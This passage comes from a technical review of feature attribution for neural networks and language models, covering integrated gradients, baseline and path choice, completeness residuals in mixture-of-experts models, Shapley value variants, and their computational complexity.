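Otherwise the kinks in a ReLU network cause few problems. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* proves that as smooth replacements for the ReLUs become sharper, the IG shares approach those of the original network, provided the path does not run along a kink. A transformer with SiLU gates, ordinary attention and RMSNorm has no kinks or jumps, so IG is complete for it as long as the integral is exact.

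### Replacing the integral with a sum

In practice, a computer evaluates the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points and averages the results:

$$\phi_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big).$$

Each point requires one forward and one backward pass. With 10 points in the running example, seven fall where the unit is active, so the average rate is 0.7 instead of 2/3, and the shares, (1.4, 0.7), add up to 2.1. With 20 points, 14 fall where the unit is active, so the sum is still 2.1. With 100 points, the sum is 2.01.

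The completeness residual measures this error. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for continuously differentiable functions, the residual equals the error of the numerical integral. But that integral is the total over all inputs, so errors in different shares can cancel without affecting the residual. A further check is to double the number of points and see whether the individual shares change.

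*GNN-VIEW* (2026) uses both checks on a graph-based model of the Earth system. The shares accounted for 99.99% of the change in a temperature prediction with 64 points, and 99.42% with only 4. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) found a residual below 1% on an image classifier at every number of points it tried, starting from 8. *Chemical Substructure Representations for Hierarchical Learning in Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2026) applied IG to two networks that predict properties of porous crystals. With 256 points, the residual was below about 3.7% for 95% of predictions with the less accurate combination of network and IG variant. With 512 points, it was about 0.5% or less for 95% of predictions with every combination.

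Language models tend to need more points. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system they describe as highly nonlinear. *XU-RS* (2026) used 128 reference inputs as baselines when applying IG to a language model. The final calculation used 512 points for 123 baselines and 2,048 for the other five, a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations.

A residual is usually given as a percentage of the score change, which becomes huge when the score hardly changes. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) therefore adds up the absolute residuals of many samples and divides by the sum of their absolute score changes. Nguyen pools the residuals of the tokens in an answer in the same way.

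### Other baselines and other paths

Any smooth path from the baseline to the input can take the place of the straight line. If $\gamma(\alpha)$ is the point that the path has reached at $\alpha$, the shares are

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(\alpha))\, \frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha.$$

The proof of completeness is the same as before, so the total is correct for every such path. The shares can be very different, as the running example shows:

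| Baseline | Path to (2, 1) | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Straight line | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| (0, 0) | First $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 0) | First $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | Straight line | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | Straight line | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All three baselines have a score of 0, so the score cannot be used to choose among them. A completeness check cannot detect a poor choice of baseline or path either, because every row has a residual of zero.

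Lerma and Lucas show geometrically how the path affects the shares. For $f = x_1 x_2$ and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis, the share of $x_1$ is the area under the path and the share of $x_2$ is the area above it. These areas fill the unit square, so the shares always sum to 1. The diagonal splits the square equally, and a path that runs below it gives more to $x_2$.

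Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and conveys a complete absence of signal. A near-zero score alone is not enough, because a photograph of a microscope with a tiny adversarial change can score zero for "elephant", and comparing an elephant with that image would produce attributions that partly reflect the microscope. An image of random noise also lacks signal, but they found that a black image may give cleaner visualizations of edges.

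With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel in the input, so a blackbird's plumage gets no credit even if the classifier relies on it. Lundstrom and colleagues review several remedies, including averaging the shares from a black and a white baseline, or from many training images. With a random baseline $X'$, the averaged shares add up to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X')]$, so the input's score is compared with the average score of the baselines. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) relates the choice of baseline to what it means for a feature to be missing. Black, blurred and random values can all represent a missing pixel, and each involves its own assumptions.

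#### Points between words

In a language model, the straight line from the baseline to the input passes through vectors that do not correspond to any text. For example, the midpoint between the zero vector and the embedding of "dog" is a vector half as long as that embedding, and it is probably not the embedding of any word in the vocabulary. The gradients along the line therefore describe the model's behavior on inputs that it does not receive in normal use.

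*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports a case in which this part of the path distorted the result. Its variant of IG measures each token's influence by the length of its integrated gradient vector. The variant gave far more influence to tokens early in the text than the gradient at the real input did, and it obscured the decisive word, "Columbia". The gradients were largest near the baseline, where the inputs were least like real text. Normalisation may partly explain this. A function that ignores the scale of a vector has a gradient inversely proportional to that scale, so shrinking the embeddings makes the gradient larger until the constant $\epsilon$ dominates the denominator.

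*Jacobian Scopes* concludes that IG performs poorly for large language models. But Datta, Wang and colleagues found its attributions reliable in a 2025 study of biases in how language models use the examples in a prompt. The Columbia example also concerns vector lengths, which are not shares and need not add up to a particular total, so it is weak evidence about IG's ordinary token attributions.

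Several methods keep the path closer to real words. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) searches the vocabulary for "anchor" words between the baseline and the input word, and places the intermediate points near them. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) starts with evenly spaced points on the straight line and searches for the nearest suitable word to each point. Both adjust the points so that each coordinate only increases or only decreases along the path.

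Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects to moving all the words at once because the sentences in between may have no clear meaning or a different one. He moves one word at a time from the baseline to its real embedding and keeps the rest of the sentence intact. He also uses the "mask" token as the baseline, because some language models learn during training to treat it as a missing word. By the fundamental theorem, the shares of the moving word's coordinates add up to the score of the full sentence minus its score with that word masked. Before any rescaling, each word's share is therefore exactly its leave-one-out effect, which two forward passes could compute without gradients. The shares of all the words no longer need to add up to one total.

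Other methods let the model influence the path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) uses the model's gradients to choose a path that picks up less noise, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight line with a curved one. These methods remain complete but generally lose linearity. If the path depends on the model, then $f$, $g$ and $f + g$ may each have a different path, so an input's share of $f + g$ need not equal its share of $f$ plus its share of $g$. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) stresses that the choice of path matters because it determines which regions of the model's behaviour enter the explanation.

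### The search for axioms that single out the straight line

Sundararajan and colleagues believed they had a principled reason to prefer the straight line, drawn from cost sharing, a branch of economics that studies how to divide the cost of a joint project among the people whose demands it serves. IG uses the same formula as a cost-sharing rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. Sundararajan and colleagues used a theorem that Eric Friedman published in 2004 to claim that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. They further claimed that IG is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry. They made an exception for averages over several paths, such as Shapley values, which can also satisfy all five axioms.

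Both claims are false as stated. Lerma and Lucas refuted the claim about symmetry. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input. A method can therefore use the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others without violating the axiom, and they gave a formula for such a path. They consider this path artificial and see no reason to prefer it to a straight line.

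Lundstrom and colleagues refuted the claim about path methods. Friedman's theorem assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody's share is negative. Neither assumption holds for a neural network, where a word can lower a score. The theorem also covers only monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction. When shares can be negative, non-monotone paths also satisfy the four axioms.

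For example, take $f = x_1 x_2$ and a path that starts at (0, 0) and goes once around the unit square through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The path returns to (0, 0), then goes through (1, 0) again and ends at (1, 1). The shares are −1 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$, which add up to 1, the change in the output. An average over monotone paths could not give $x_1$ a negative share here, because raising $x_1$ never lowers the output anywhere in the square.

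Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the theorem by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that if the score never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values, no feature may get a negative share. A method satisfies this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. They also found that two later uniqueness claims for path methods and IG failed for the same reason. It is still unknown whether every method that satisfies the original four axioms is an average over paths of some kind.

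#### Four sets of axioms that do single out IG

In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations*, which appeared in its journal version in 2025, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that each of four sets of axioms leaves only IG:

| Methods considered | Axioms that leave only IG |
|---|---|
| Monotone path methods | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All attribution methods | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
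| All attribution methods | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
| All attribution methods, for analytic functions | A fixed rule for dividing products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation |

Affine scale invariance requires that the shares not depend on units, so converting a temperature input from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjusting the model to match, must not change any attribution. This axiom closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. If every feature differs from its baseline value, we can choose units in which the baseline is 0 and the input is 1 for every feature. All the features are then equal at both ends of the path, so the symmetry axiom applies to every pair. If two features had different values somewhere along the path, a symmetric function such as their product, restricted to the part of the path where they differ, would give them unequal shares.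 All the features must therefore move together along the diagonal, which becomes the straight line from $x'$ to $x$ when we convert back to the original units.

Proportionality applies to functions that depend only on the sum of their inputs. With a baseline of zero, it requires each input's share to be proportional to the input's value. The running example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, is such a function. At (2, 1), the shares must be in the ratio 2 to 1, and completeness requires them to add up to 2, so they are 4/3 and 2/3.

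The symmetric monotonicity axiom compares slopes and leads to the same shares. If one function's slope in $x_i$ is no larger than another function's slope in $x_j$ everywhere between baseline and input, then the share of $x_i$ per unit of distance must be no larger than that of $x_j$. A feature that stays at its baseline value gets nothing. In the running example, the slopes for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal everywhere, so they must get equal shares per unit of distance. For networks with ReLUs, the theorem also requires either non-decreasing positivity or a version of the axiom that does not use derivatives.

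For a product of powers, IG divides the credit in proportion to the exponents. With a baseline of zero, $x_1^{100} x_2$ equals $2^{101}$ at (2, 2), and IG assigns 100/101 of that to $x_1$. Shapley values divide it equally between the two features. One reason for the equal split is that setting either feature to zero removes the entire output, though Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call it naive.

The four theorems are sound, but they are persuasive only if one accepts the axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn write that proportionality seems more natural for investors sharing a return than for the inputs of a network. They doubt that any single attribution method is best, and use the less common axioms as a guide to the settings in which IG is preferable. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that, for a given smooth path, a set of axioms forces the path-integral formula, which leaves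 only the choice of path in dispute.

#### An argument from coordinates

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a different argument for the straight line in *Interpretability*, a post about attribution between the internal layers of a network. The coordinate axes of a hidden layer usually have no special meaning, so an investigator may rotate them until the current vector, measured from the baseline, lies entirely along the first axis. All the other coordinates are then zero, and the argument requires that they get no credit. The straight line meets this requirement because it never leaves the first axis. Any other monotone path leaves the axis at some point, and the post gives a function for which such a path credits a direction in which the vector has no component.

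The argument relies on Friedman's theorem to exclude everything except averages of monotone paths, so it has the gap that Lundstrom and colleagues identified. Adding non-decreasing positivity would close it. The rotation axiom is also harder to justify for the inputs of a language model. The coordinates within one token's embedding have no special meaning, but a rotation that mixed two tokens would destroy the division of the text into tokens, which is meaningful. If the axiom covers only rotations within a token's embedding, each embedding must move along a straight line, but the tokens could still move one after another.

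Apollo Research also had no principled way to choose the baseline. The shares can fail to add up consistently from layer to layer with either zero or the average activation, though both seem like natural choices. In the comments on the post, one reader doubted that the derivative near the baseline should matter and saw no need for completeness. The reply was that the numbers hardly count as attributions without a constraint like this on their total size.

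### Where completeness fails in practice

Some language models violate the conditions of the completeness proof because they use mixture-of-experts layers, which switch abruptly between small networks as the input changes. Such a layer replaces a single MLP with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, using weights that depend on the same scores and change smoothly with the input.

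A toy model with one input shows why no gradient records the effect of a switch. Suppose that expert A returns $x$, expert B returns $x + 3$, and the router changes from A to B at $x = 1/2$. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, the output rises from 0 to 4. The slope is 1 on both sides of the switch, and at the switch itself the output jumps by 3 and has no derivative. IG therefore assigns 1 unit to the input, and the residual is 3 however many points the sum uses. In general,

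$$f(x) - f(x') = \sum_i \phi_i + \sum_k J_k,$$

where $J_k$ is the size of the $k$-th jump along the path. In a real layer, the departing expert and the arriving one have equal router scores at the moment of the switch, so they get the same weight. The jump comes from the difference between their outputs.

Nguyen measured the effect on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with about 7 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active for each token. The model answered 60 factual questions, and Nguyen explained the logit of each generated token relative to a baseline of zero embeddings. In one version, the router chose the experts again at every point on the path. In the other, it kept the experts it had chosen for the real input, and only their weights could change.

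With fresh routing, the median residual was 56% of the score change at 20 points, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200. The residual can exceed 100% when a coarse sum overshoots. With fixed routing, the median fell from 37% at 50 points to 17% at 200. Fixed routing gave the smaller residual on all 60 questions at 50 points and on 57 at 200. Since the two versions differ only in how experts are selected, this is good evidence that switching experts causes much of the residual.

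Something besides switching probably contributes to the residual. Jumps alone would leave a residual that settles at a constant value as the number of points grows, and the residual with fresh routing had not settled. The 17% that remained with fixed routing must also have another source, such as too few points. Nguyen ran the model in a 16-bit number format with only two to three significant digits, which may have added some rounding error. In pilot runs on two other models, Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral, the residual was also large and erratic with fresh routing, and fixing the routing changed it substantially without bringing it close to zero.

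Nguyen's test on a linear model makes a coding error less likely, but it cannot show how many points a nonlinear model needs. The gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere, so a single point already gives the exact answer.

Fixing the routing also changes what the shares explain. If expert B handles the whole path in the toy model, the score rises from 3 to 4, and the input's share of 1 accounts for the whole increase. In the original model, the score rose by 4, and 3 of those units came from the switch between experts. Fixed routing removes those 3 units by changing the score at the baseline. As with frozen attention weights, the shares have the right sum for a modified model but leave out the input's effect on the frozen part.

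Nguyen also tested Steerling-8B, a masked-diffusion language model. Such a model starts with every position of the answer masked and fills the positions in over several rounds. The order in which it fills them is a discrete choice too, but Nguyen's calculation replays the order from the original generation, so no switch occurs along the path. The residual, as a percentage of the score change, generally fell as the number of points grew:

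| Points | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 97 | 88 | 47 | 26 | 18 | – | – | – |
| Instruction-tuned model | 128 | 72 | 74 | 27 | 21 | 24 | 15 | 13 |

The contrast with OLMoE fits the explanation in terms of switches, but the two models also differ in architecture, size and training data, so Nguyen compares only the shapes of the curves. The error also declines slowly. For a smooth function and a fine enough grid, it should be roughly inversely proportional to the number of points, so going from 128 to 2,048 points should cut it to about a sixteenth. In the instruction-tuned model it only halved. Even without a switch on the path, 2,048 gradient evaluations left 13% of the score change unaccounted for.

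## Removing inputs: leave-one-out and Shapley values

An investigator can also measure each input's leave-one-out effect directly, without gradients, by setting the input to its baseline value and running the model again. This takes one extra forward pass per input. The resulting change in output is, by definition, the exact effect of that one removal. There is no integral to approximate, and jumps in the function don't cause errors. In the toy mixture-of-experts model, where IG credited the only input with 1 unit out of 4, removing the input lowers the score by the full 4.

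However, the effects of separate removals need not add up to the total. In the running example, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at (2, 1), setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output from 2 to 0, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it from 2 to 1. The leave-one-out effects are (2, 1), which sum to 3, but the output rose by only 2 from the baseline. (Gradient times input gave the same numbers, because neither removal pushes the quantity inside the ReLU below zero.)

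The extra unit comes from an interaction between the inputs. Let $v(S)$ be the score when the inputs in the set $S$ have their real values and the others are at baseline. Here $v(\varnothing) = 0$, $v(\{1\}) = 1$, $v(\{2\}) = 0$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 2$. One of the 2 units appears only when both inputs are present. Removing either input eliminates that unit, so both leave-one-out effects include it.

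Redundancy causes the opposite error. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ equals 1 at (1, 1), and it still equals 1 if just one input is set to 0. Both leave-one-out effects are therefore 0, although the inputs together raised the output by 1. Similarly, if a prompt states the same fact in two sentences, deleting either one can leave the answer unchanged, so someone who tests one sentence at a time may conclude that neither matters.

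For two inputs, the sum of the leave-one-out effects exceeds the true total by

$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing),$$

which is 1 in the running example and −1 for the maximum.

### Averaging over orders of arrival

We could also add each input to the baseline on its own, instead of removing it from the full set. In the running example this gives (1, 0), which sums to one unit too few. Shapley values average each input's effect over these two extremes and every case between them. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants, and in attribution the participants are the inputs.

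The procedure starts with every feature at its baseline and switches them to their real values one at a time, in a random order. Each feature is assigned the change in output when it is switched, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders. In the running example, if $x_1$ is switched first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and $x_2$ then raises it from 1 to 2. If $x_2$ is switched first, the output stays at 0, and $x_1$ then raises it to 2. Averaging (1, 1) and (2, 0) gives the shares (3/2, 1/2).

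For $n$ features, the average is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,n\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ arrive before $i$. Within any one order, the changes add up to the score with all features present minus $v(\varnothing)$, so their averages over all orders add up to the same difference.

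Shapley proved that no other rule for dividing the total satisfies completeness (which game theorists call efficiency), symmetry, dummy and linearity together. Consider a function that equals 1 when every member of some team of inputs is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives inputs outside the team nothing, and symmetry and completeness divide the 1 equally among the members. Any $v$ with $v(\varnothing) = 0$ is a weighted sum of such team functions, so linearity determines its shares. The running example is the sum of the team functions for $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_1, x_2\}$, so $x_1$ gets $1 + 1/2$ and $x_2$ gets $1/2$.

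These shares have the right sum, but they differ from the effects of removing each input. Removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 2, but its share is 3/2. For the maximum, each input gets 1/2, although removing either one alone changes nothing. Impossibility results also limit what complete methods such as SHAP can reveal about a model's behaviour.

### Why integrated gradients gives different shares

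IG and Shapley values are both complete, but they divide the threshold of 1 differently in the running example. IG subtracts it from the two inputs in proportion to their size, which gave (4/3, 2/3). The Shapley procedure adds each input all at once and subtracts the whole threshold from whichever is added first. Each input comes first in half the orderings, so averaging over them subtracts 1/2 from each.

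Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe the difference in terms of paths. If the baseline and the input are opposite corners of a box, IG follows the diagonal, and Shapley values average over all the shortest routes along the edges. To connect the two methods, we can cut each feature into $m$ equal steps, treat every step as a separate participant, and add up the Shapley values of each feature's steps. As $m$ grows, the random routes through the resulting grid concentrate around the diagonal, and for a smooth function the shares approach those of IG. In this sense, the Aumann–Shapley rule extends Shapley's to continuous quantities. In the running example, one step per input gives (1.5, 0.5), two steps happen to give IG's (4/3, 2/3) exactly, and three steps give (1.35, 0.65).

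Sundararajan and Najmi also compare the methods on $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (5, 1), with a zero baseline. IG assigns the whole output of 1 to $x_2$, because $x_2$ is the smaller input all along the straight path from the baseline. The Shapley shares are 1/2 each, because the minimum stays at 0 until both inputs are present. (They print 2.5 and −1.5 for the Shapley shares, which does not follow from their formula.) For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at the same point, the output is 216. IG assigns 180 to $x_1$ and 36 to $x_2$, in proportion to the inputs, while the Shapley shares are 170 and 46. They find IG "a bit more principled" on the cube, but see no obvious winner on the minimum.

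The four axioms are not enough to choose between the methods. Only one rule satisfies them when a feature is either present or absent, but infinitely many do when a feature can also take the values in between. Sundararajan and Najmi use results from cost sharing to argue that adding proportionality leads to IG, while adding demand monotonicity leads to Shapley values. Demand monotonicity requires that if the score never falls as a feature rises, raising the feature never lowers its share.

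The two methods also feed the model different inputs. On an image with a black baseline, IG uses dimmed copies of the whole picture, while the Shapley procedure uses mixtures of real and black pixels. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the mixtures less realistic. For text, it is less clear which method's inputs are less realistic, since a Shapley evaluation may leave gaps in a sentence, but the remaining words are all real.

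### What it means for an input to be absent

So far, an absent feature has taken its baseline value. Researchers have used at least two other definitions, which average over data instead of using one reference input. In the formulas below, $\bar S$ is the set of absent features, and $X$ is a random input from the data.

| Version | Absent features take | Value function $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One fixed reference value each | $f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$ |
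| Marginal, or interventional | Values from random examples, whatever the present features are | $\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$ |
| Conditional, or observational | Values from examples that match the present features | $\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$ |

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the marginal version's shares are the average of the baseline version's shares over all the examples in the background data. The marginal and conditional versions agree when the features are independent, but Sarpong and Commey stress that they generally differ otherwise.

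Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a small example of how much they can differ. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns $x_1$ while ignoring $x_2$. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and each value occurs half the time. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the difference to divide between the two inputs is 1/2.

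Under the marginal version, fixing $x_2$ at 1 does not affect the random value of $x_1$, so the expected output stays at 1/2 and the shares are (1/2, 0). Under the conditional version, $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$, so the expected output rises to 1. The ignored input $x_2$ therefore gets 1/2 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second, which average to 1/4, and the shares are (1/4, 1/4).

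This does not violate the dummy axiom, because Shapley's theorem concerns $v$, not the model $f$. Adding $x_2$ to the set changes the conditional $v$, even though $f$ never uses $x_2$. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that, with so many possible value functions, the uniqueness theorem is not a meaningful reason to prefer any particular version.

They found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten features. The conditional version gave credit to the ignored features, while the baseline version gave them none. They also found that the conditional version can fail when it is computed directly from the training examples. If every value in the input is unique in the data, the first feature added matches only one example and gets all the credit. Each feature comes first equally often, so they all get equal shares, whatever the model computes. Adding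 a tiny amount of noise to the data was enough to cause this. Counting close examples as matches helps, but there is no obvious rule for how close they should be.

### The dispute over which version to use

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who popularised Shapley values for machine learning in 2017, defined their method, SHAP, with the conditional version. Because that version is hard to compute, they assumed that the features are independent and approximated it with the marginal one. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with the marginal version.

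Their reason is causal. The number in the model's weight field causes the output, not the patient's actual weight. Changing that number by hand leaves the other fields as they were, so an investigator measuring its effect should average over the other fields without conditioning on it. They wrote partly to discourage other researchers from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional version.

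Defenders of the conditional version object that the marginal one evaluates the model on impossible inputs, such as a person with an adult's height and a baby's weight. Training does not ensure sensible outputs for such inputs, yet those outputs affect the shares. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) treats this as an important difference between the versions and proposes a decomposition that unifies them. The conditional version mostly avoids impossible inputs but requires an estimate of how the features depend on one another. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that errors in that estimate carry over to the shares.

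In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. For a rejected loan applicant, the bank's model matters, so the shares should be true to the model. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set the top ones to their average values. The marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than the conditional one. This was almost guaranteed, since for a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$ and feature averages $\mu_i$, the marginal share is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is exactly how much the output drops when feature $i$ is set to its average.

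Their other example uses real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. A sparse linear model tends to give weight to only one gene in a correlated group, so the conditional version, which spreads credit over the group, recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal version did. But an elastic net, a linear model that itself spreads weight over correlated genes, gave similar results with marginal shares. The test therefore supports the conditional version only if the researcher has to keep the sparse model.

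Conditional Shapley values can credit a feature that the model does not use, and both sides can cite this as evidence. Chen and colleagues predicted mortality from four features in a US health survey, leaving out body mass index. The conditional version still credited body mass index because that measure correlates with features in the model, such as waist size. Chen and colleagues suggest this could help detect a model that relies on stand-ins for a characteristic it is not supposed to use. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor would read the credit as proof that the model uses the excluded characteristic directly.

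Practitioners tend to use the marginal version. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a popular program for tree-based models, use it by default, as does KernelSHAP. Among the other options, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses assumptions about which features cause which others, so that a feature also gets credit for its effect on the prediction through the features it influences.

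The baseline or marginal version seems better suited to finding which part of a prompt produced an answer, because that question is about the model. Words predict one another so well that the conditional version could credit a word the model ignored. But the objection about impossible inputs still applies, since a prompt whose removed words are replaced with random ones may be close to gibberish.

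It is also unclear how much the choice of version helps people who rely on explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. Participants were no more accurate with any version than with no explanation, but explanations consistently made them more confident.

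### Estimating Shapley values

The direct formula takes even more computation in the marginal version, because every set of features requires one model evaluation per background example. With twenty features and 100 examples, explaining one output takes about 100 million evaluations.

The simplest alternative is to average over a random sample of orders. The shares then add up to the total in every sample, but halving the typical error takes about four times as many orders. KernelSHAP instead fits an additive model, $v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i$, to the scores $v(S)$ by weighted least squares, with the weight

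$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

for each set. With ten features, a set of one or nine gets a weight of 0.1, and a set of five gets only about 0.0014. If the fit includes every set, and we force it to be exact for the empty and full sets, its coefficients are the Shapley values. KernelSHAP uses a sample of sets, so it returns an estimate.

DeepSHAP saves time by applying the Shapley rule to one layer of a network at a time, so its shares can differ from the Shapley values of the whole network. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with the function $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), with a zero baseline. The three inputs play symmetric roles, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the network multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ and then multiplies the result by $x_3$, DeepSHAP gives half to $x_3$ and a quarter to each of the others. If it multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$ first, $x_1$ gets the half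 instead. The method therefore violates both symmetry and implementation invariance.

### When exact computation is feasible

For neural networks in general, no algorithm can compute Shapley values exactly in polynomial time unless P = NP. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, show that this holds even for the simplest version, which uses a single baseline. Part of their proof turns a voting problem into a network. Suppose voter $j$ has $w_j$ votes and a motion needs $q$ votes to pass. Deciding whether a given voter can ever change the result is NP-hard. If a network computes the result of the vote, with an input of 1 for each supporter and a baseline of 0, a voter's Shapley value is positive exactly when that voter can change the result. A polynomial-time algorithm for Shapley values would therefore solve the voting problem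 in polynomial time.

They build such networks from sigmoid units, which approximate the vote closely enough, and from recurrent ReLU units. For whole-number votes, two ordinary ReLUs are sufficient:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j w_j x_j - q + 1\Big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j w_j x_j - q\Big)$$

equals 1 if the motion passes and 0 if it fails. So even a feed-forward network with one tiny hidden layer can be a hard case, provided its weights are very large numbers. For recurrent ReLU networks, the marginal version is also NP-hard, even when the features are independent.

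Shapley values are much easier to compute for simpler models. Marzouk and colleagues prove that the baseline and marginal versions take polynomial time for linear regression, single decision trees and ensembles that add up the numerical outputs of their trees. Because Shapley values are linear in the model, an algorithm can handle each tree in such an ensemble separately. This doesn't work if the trees vote on a class, and even the baseline version is then NP-hard. The conditional version is NP-hard even for a single tree when the distribution comes from a finite dataset, which is another practical reason why the marginal version is popular.

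*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) adds linear recurrent networks and tensor trains, which represent a function as a chain of small arrays multiplied together. It also studies binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1. Computing exact Shapley values for binarized networks remains hard even when their depth is constant, but takes polynomial time when their width is bounded. Current language models are neither narrow nor binarized, so this result does not apply to them.

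### Provable bounds for trained networks

The hardness results concern the worst case, and the shares may be easier to compute for a trained network. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) takes advantage of this with VeriSHAP, an algorithm that returns guaranteed lower and upper bounds for each share and narrows them until they meet.

To bound the share of feature $i$, the algorithm looks at the change in score when $i$ arrives, for a whole group of sets at once. A group consists of all the sets that include certain features and exclude certain others, with the remaining features undecided. Bound propagation, a technique from neural network verification, passes the range of possible inputs through the network layer by layer and yields limits that the change cannot exceed anywhere in the group. If the group fixes $s$ features and includes $r$ of them, the Shapley weights of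 its sets add up to

$$\frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}.$$

The algorithm multiplies each group's limits by these weights and adds up the results to get bounds on the share. If the bounds are too loose, it splits a group in two according to whether one more feature is present. It never has to split a group whose limits are already equal.

In the running example, $x_1$ adds 1 without $x_2$ and 2 with it, so the tightest possible limits on its share before any split are 1 and 2. Splitting on $x_2$ gives two groups of sets, each with weight 1/2. The change is exactly 1 in one group and 2 in the other, so the share is 3/2. With many features, the algorithm saves computation when the change is constant within a group, because it can then settle millions of sets in one step. For a linear model, the change is constant across all sets, so the algorithm needs no splits.

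Boetius and colleagues compared VeriSHAP with an optimised program that tries every set. They explained ten inputs for each of several small, fully connected networks, using the marginal version with 100 background examples and one GPU. The table gives median times in seconds. "Within 10%" means that each share differs from the midpoint of its bounds by at most 10% of the network's output.

| Dataset | Features | Hidden layers | Every set | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
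|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 32, 32 | 4 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| German credit | 20 | 8 | 9 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Mushroom | 22 | 8 | – | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| Credit default | 23 | 64, 64, 64 | – | 127 | 132 | 133 |
| Automobile | 25 | 32, 32 | – | 81 | 213 | 316 |
| Steel faults | 27 | 8, 8 | – | 37 | 322 | – |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 32, 32 | – | 49 | 322 | – |
| Annealing | 38 | 32, 32 | – | 269 | – | – |
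| Sonar | 60 | 32, 32 | – | 13 | – | – |

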